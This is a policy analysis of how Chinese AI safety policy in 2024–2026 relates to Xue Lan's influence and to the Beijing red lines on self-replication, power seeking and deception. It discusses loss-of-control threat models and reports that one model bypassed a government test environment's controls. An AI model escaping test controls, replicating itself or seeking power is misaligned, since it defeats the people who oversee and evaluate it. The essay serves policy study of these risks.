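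The timing fits, but it is weak evidence that Xue influenced the policy. He is a plausible source for the April wording, because the 2021 Norms already included calls for risk monitoring and an early-warning mechanism, and he had lectured the Politburo on emergency management. But these terms are also common in Chinese emergency planning, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 already listed AI safety among the risks to monitor. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, and they describe the group's views as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

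### Other possible sources

The case for Xue's influence is weakest at ruling out the influence of other people. Gao Wen warned in a paper he co-authored in 2021 that if an artificial general intelligence began to improve itself, the result would by default be catastrophic. He worried about this before Xue did, and he had lectured the Politburo on AI.

Yao has mentioned AI safety in public talks since about 2020. He is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. He is blunter than Xue. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated".

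Fu Ying's strength is her connection to China's diplomats. In 2019 she led work on a separate set of AI principles, which also said that AI should be safe and controllable. The human-control clause in Xi's Initiative may have come through the foreign ministry. AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) shows that China's UN ambassador was already stressing human control three months before the Initiative.

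Xi announced his Initiative about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, so the summit can't explain the clause. But it largely explains CnAISDA, because without the British and American institutes, China would have had nothing to build a counterpart to.

Xue is more likely to have influenced the official language of AI governance and the design of institutions, as one would expect of a public policy scholar, than the leadership's worries about catastrophic AI. Gao and Yao voiced those worries earlier and with more technical authority. Even on language and institutions, it is hard to separate Xue's part from those of the people he worked with.

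### Influence in the other direction

It is also possible that the government influences Xue more than he influences it, and that a scholar in his position carries Beijing's views abroad. CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national ones. Xue has also defended government practice to foreign readers. In his 2019 interview with the South China Morning Post, he said facial recognition solved "quite a big problem" in finding pickpockets or lost children in crowded places, and asked people not to rush to judge which country was right.

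The best reply to the suspicion that Chinese warnings about AI are a show for foreigners is Logogram's point that most of them are in Chinese. Many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. The author accepts that prominent experts sometimes act as mouthpieces, but thinks they have considerable leeway while the leadership has not settled on a view. The scientists in Logogram's survey are Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, not Xue, though he too has raised loss of control with domestic audiences.

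This is a good answer to the charge of performance, but it does not show that the leadership listened. Someone giving a speech in Chinese could as easily be passing the party's line on to the public as putting a new idea to the party. The dates are more useful, because Xue's committee published the human-control clause in 2021, two years before Xi announced it, and so was not simply repeating his words. Statements made since October 2023 don't help in this way, because anyone in China who calls for human control of AI is now also quoting Xi.

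## How closely Chinese policy matches the five red lines

Whatever Xue's role in it, China has issued a good deal of policy on AI safety since he signed the Beijing statement. The policy is hard to compare with the statement because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Officials use it for anything from politically sensitive chatbot answers to an AI system that escapes human control, so an official "safety assessment" may be a check on political content.

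China's first AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations. Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's economic and social rights. They did not address extreme risks.

### Registration for public chatbots

The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, seven months before the Beijing meeting. Under Article 17, a company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which China has kept a register since 2022.

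Both duties are binding, and on paper they resemble the registration and proof of safety that the IDAIS signatories wanted. But the Chinese duties depend on who uses the service, not on computing power or capability. A company must file a fairly weak chatbot if it is open to the public, but the measures exempt a much more capable model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap for the first red line, because a model that helps to build its own successor does so inside the company, perhaps months before the public sees either model.

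### Extreme risks enter the official texts

In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for about five years. Their decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The clause appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. Sheehan concludes from this placement that, in using the word *anquan*, the leaders had large-scale threats to public safety in mind. Later Party commentaries were less clear. One official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an op-ed in People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology".

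Plenum decisions direct officials but give companies no specific rules to follow, and this one named none of the red lines. Many observers expected it to lead to a Chinese institute that would test frontier models. According to the 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the body that emerged, CnAISDA, was not set up to do significant testing of its own.

The closest match to the red lines is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first published in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, summarises the framework's worst case. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans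 for control. The 2024 version therefore covered two of the Beijing red lines, replication and power seeking, six months after the meeting. It also covered AI that helps non-experts design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and AI that automatically finds and exploits software vulnerabilities.

Version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, released in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Version 3.0 (2026) goes further. Its preface says that AI has already begun to show self-accelerating, recursive self-improvement (repeatedly improving itself), and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape their control. In two years, TC260 went from treating loss of control as a distant scenario to describing one of its possible causes as already under way.

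Unlike the Beijing statement, TC260's framework treats these behaviours as risks for companies to classify and manage, not as red lines. The framework isn't compulsory, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. That gives it more weight than a purely voluntary code, because companies know regulators may judge them by it. Wen also described the annual revisions as moving in small, quick steps, which is very close to Xue's agile governance. The framework's second principle includes the term "agile governance".

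In May 2026, the internet regulator and other agencies issued more specific guidelines on AI agents, though these are not law. The guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and for users to keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They bear most directly on the red line about power seeking, because an agent that can't overrule its user has less room to acquire access it doesn't need.

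### What companies have promised and done

Zhipu AI signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments through an industry alliance. A slightly expanded version followed in July 2025, without DeepSeek. All of these promises were voluntary, and AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled them. (Compliance elsewhere was patchy too.)

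Chinese companies also published very little about safety until recently. Thorbecke's column on the Chinese industry, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published a safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

Several leading companies did much more in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, which is relevant to the red lines on replication and power seeking. Moonshot reduced the cyberattack capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro after its earlier Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a British government test environment in August. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing it in stages,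 and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

These steps are more convincing than the earlier pledges because some of them require the companies to give something up. But no company has adopted the red lines as limits on what it will build, and Zhipu's plans may conflict with the first one. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If "fully" is literal, such a model could improve itself without human assistance, an ability the Beijing statement forbids. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to be safe. He may well be right, but no such cooperation exists yet.

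### Law and diplomacy in 2026

The revised Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and ranks above all the measures described so far. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article is binding, but it sets tasks for the state and includes no test that developers must pass for any of the red lines.

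At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and repeated that AI should always remain under human control. The speech has no legal force, but officials act quickly on such speeches. One of his four points was to "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控), and the same words appeared as a guiding principle in TC260's framework two months later.

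China also founded WAICO in Shanghai that month. The Beijing statement called for international institutions with enforcement powers, and WAICO is at least an institution that governments can join. But its stated purpose includes AI development as well as governance, and Chinese officials present it largely as a response to the needs of developing countries. Xue was still proposing working groups on extreme risks in October, which suggests that these risks were not yet an established part of WAICO's work.

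When Xi visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed, according to the White House, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank, points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. The incident channel resembles the notification mechanism that Xue favours and could matter for any of the red lines, but a government would normally use it only after something had gone wrong. Little came of the follow-up talks in November. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what they were.

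The newest commitment may be the most important. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still has no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A life-cycle standard could in principle cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures leave out, but Wang did not mention extreme risks.

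### The comparison

The table compares each red line and each main enforcement demand with the closest Chinese measure as of early December 2026. "Voluntary" includes official guidance that companies have no legal duty to follow.

| Beijing statement | Nearest Chinese measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Framework: self-replication since 2024, recursive self-improvement in 3.0 | Voluntary |
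| Power seeking | Framework since 2024; 2026 guidelines on AI agents | Voluntary |
| Assisting weapon development | Framework: misuse by non-experts | Voluntary |
| Cyberattacks | Framework: automated attacks; ordinary law on hacking applies to people, not to a model's abilities | Voluntary |
| Deception of designers or regulators | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for strategic deception | Voluntary |
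| Registration above a threshold of computing power or capability | Filing of public generative AI services | Binding, but with a different trigger |
| Developers must prove that a model will not cross a red line | Security assessment of public services | Binding, but not a test for the red lines |
| International audit of national rules | No equivalent; developers may commission outside assessments of their own models | None |
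| One third of AI research and development budgets for safety | No spending requirement | None |

China has addressed most of the red lines in some official text, but only as guidance. The binding duties are in the lower half of the table, and they were designed mainly for other purposes. Still, companies in China must already satisfy a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. Adding a test for self-replication or help with weapons to that review would be a much smaller step than building a licensing system from nothing.

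### Real movement or growth first

On one reading, the Chinese leadership is starting to take extreme risks seriously and binding rules will follow. The best recent evidence is Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The editors of Qiushi's website reprinted the passage 11 days later, so they evidently did not regard it as a mistake.

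The essay's remedies are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that no one may cross, but doesn't define any, and in the same sentence asks for room for industry to innovate. Qing Yuan recommends starting international cooperation with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This postpones work on the risk that supposedly threatens human survival, though it may be sensible diplomacy. Some readers also take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

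Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) provide less public evidence in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*. They studied the Chinese response to a September essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier development. In conversations, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in a slowdown as one possible response. Most of the wider community was sceptical of Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown could work. Sheehan and Zhuang argue that this scepticism leaves more room for policy than outright rejection would.

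Thorbecke gives another reason to expect action, even if scientists persuade no one. The Party is preoccupied with staying in control and has little to gain from autonomous systems that could threaten that.

The other reading is that growth comes first and safety is pursued only as far as it is compatible with growth. Chinese policy advisers often cite a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Even TC260's Framework 3.0, a document about safety, makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The current Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026).

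In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a market regulation official describes 29 general standards and 49 for particular industries, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The article mentions a guideline on the risks of generative AI, but the examples are deepfakes and "poisoned" models, which someone has corrupted through their training data. The article does not mention loss of control or weapons.

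The harsh official response to Amodei is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems. China's foreign ministry called his essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". But Amodei had also asked for tighter export controls to preserve America's lead, and Sheehan and Zhuang found that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how he and others treat China. An official could dislike the essay for that reason and still worry about loss of control.

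The lack of binding tests is much stronger evidence. As of early December 2026, no known national rule in China requires a developer to test a model for any of the five red lines before using or releasing it. Existing standards allow outside safety assessments but do not require them. The growth-first reading explains this better, because the official measures on extreme risks have so far cost companies very little.

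Officials may also be sincere about the danger but confident they can manage it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official who believes that could warn about human survival in November and see no need for strict limits in December. That confidence may be misplaced. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The News International, thinks neither the Chinese nor the American government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

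### Evidence that would decide

More speeches and essays would not show which reading is correct, because they are likely under both. In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would give real powers to institutions focused on frontier safety, and whether regulators would make laboratories' safety tests compulsory. Two years later, CnAISDA exists but has no regulatory powers, and the tests are still voluntary.

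The promised AI law and standards would strongly support the first reading if they required developers to test for the red lines, covered models in internal use, and let a regulator refuse permission. The labels on the standards would also help show which reading is right, since China marks compulsory national standards "GB" and recommended ones "GB/T". If the law instead deals mainly with content, data and industrial support, and leaves extreme risks to guidance, the growth-first reading will be hard to reject.

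The clearest sign of real movement would be a regulator delaying an important Chinese model because it had failed a test for self-replication or help with weapons, even while American competitors were moving ahead. A fully self-training model from Zhipu would be an obvious candidate for such a delay. Another sign would be Beijing using the incident channel to tell Washington about a dangerous failure in a Chinese system before anyone else had found out.
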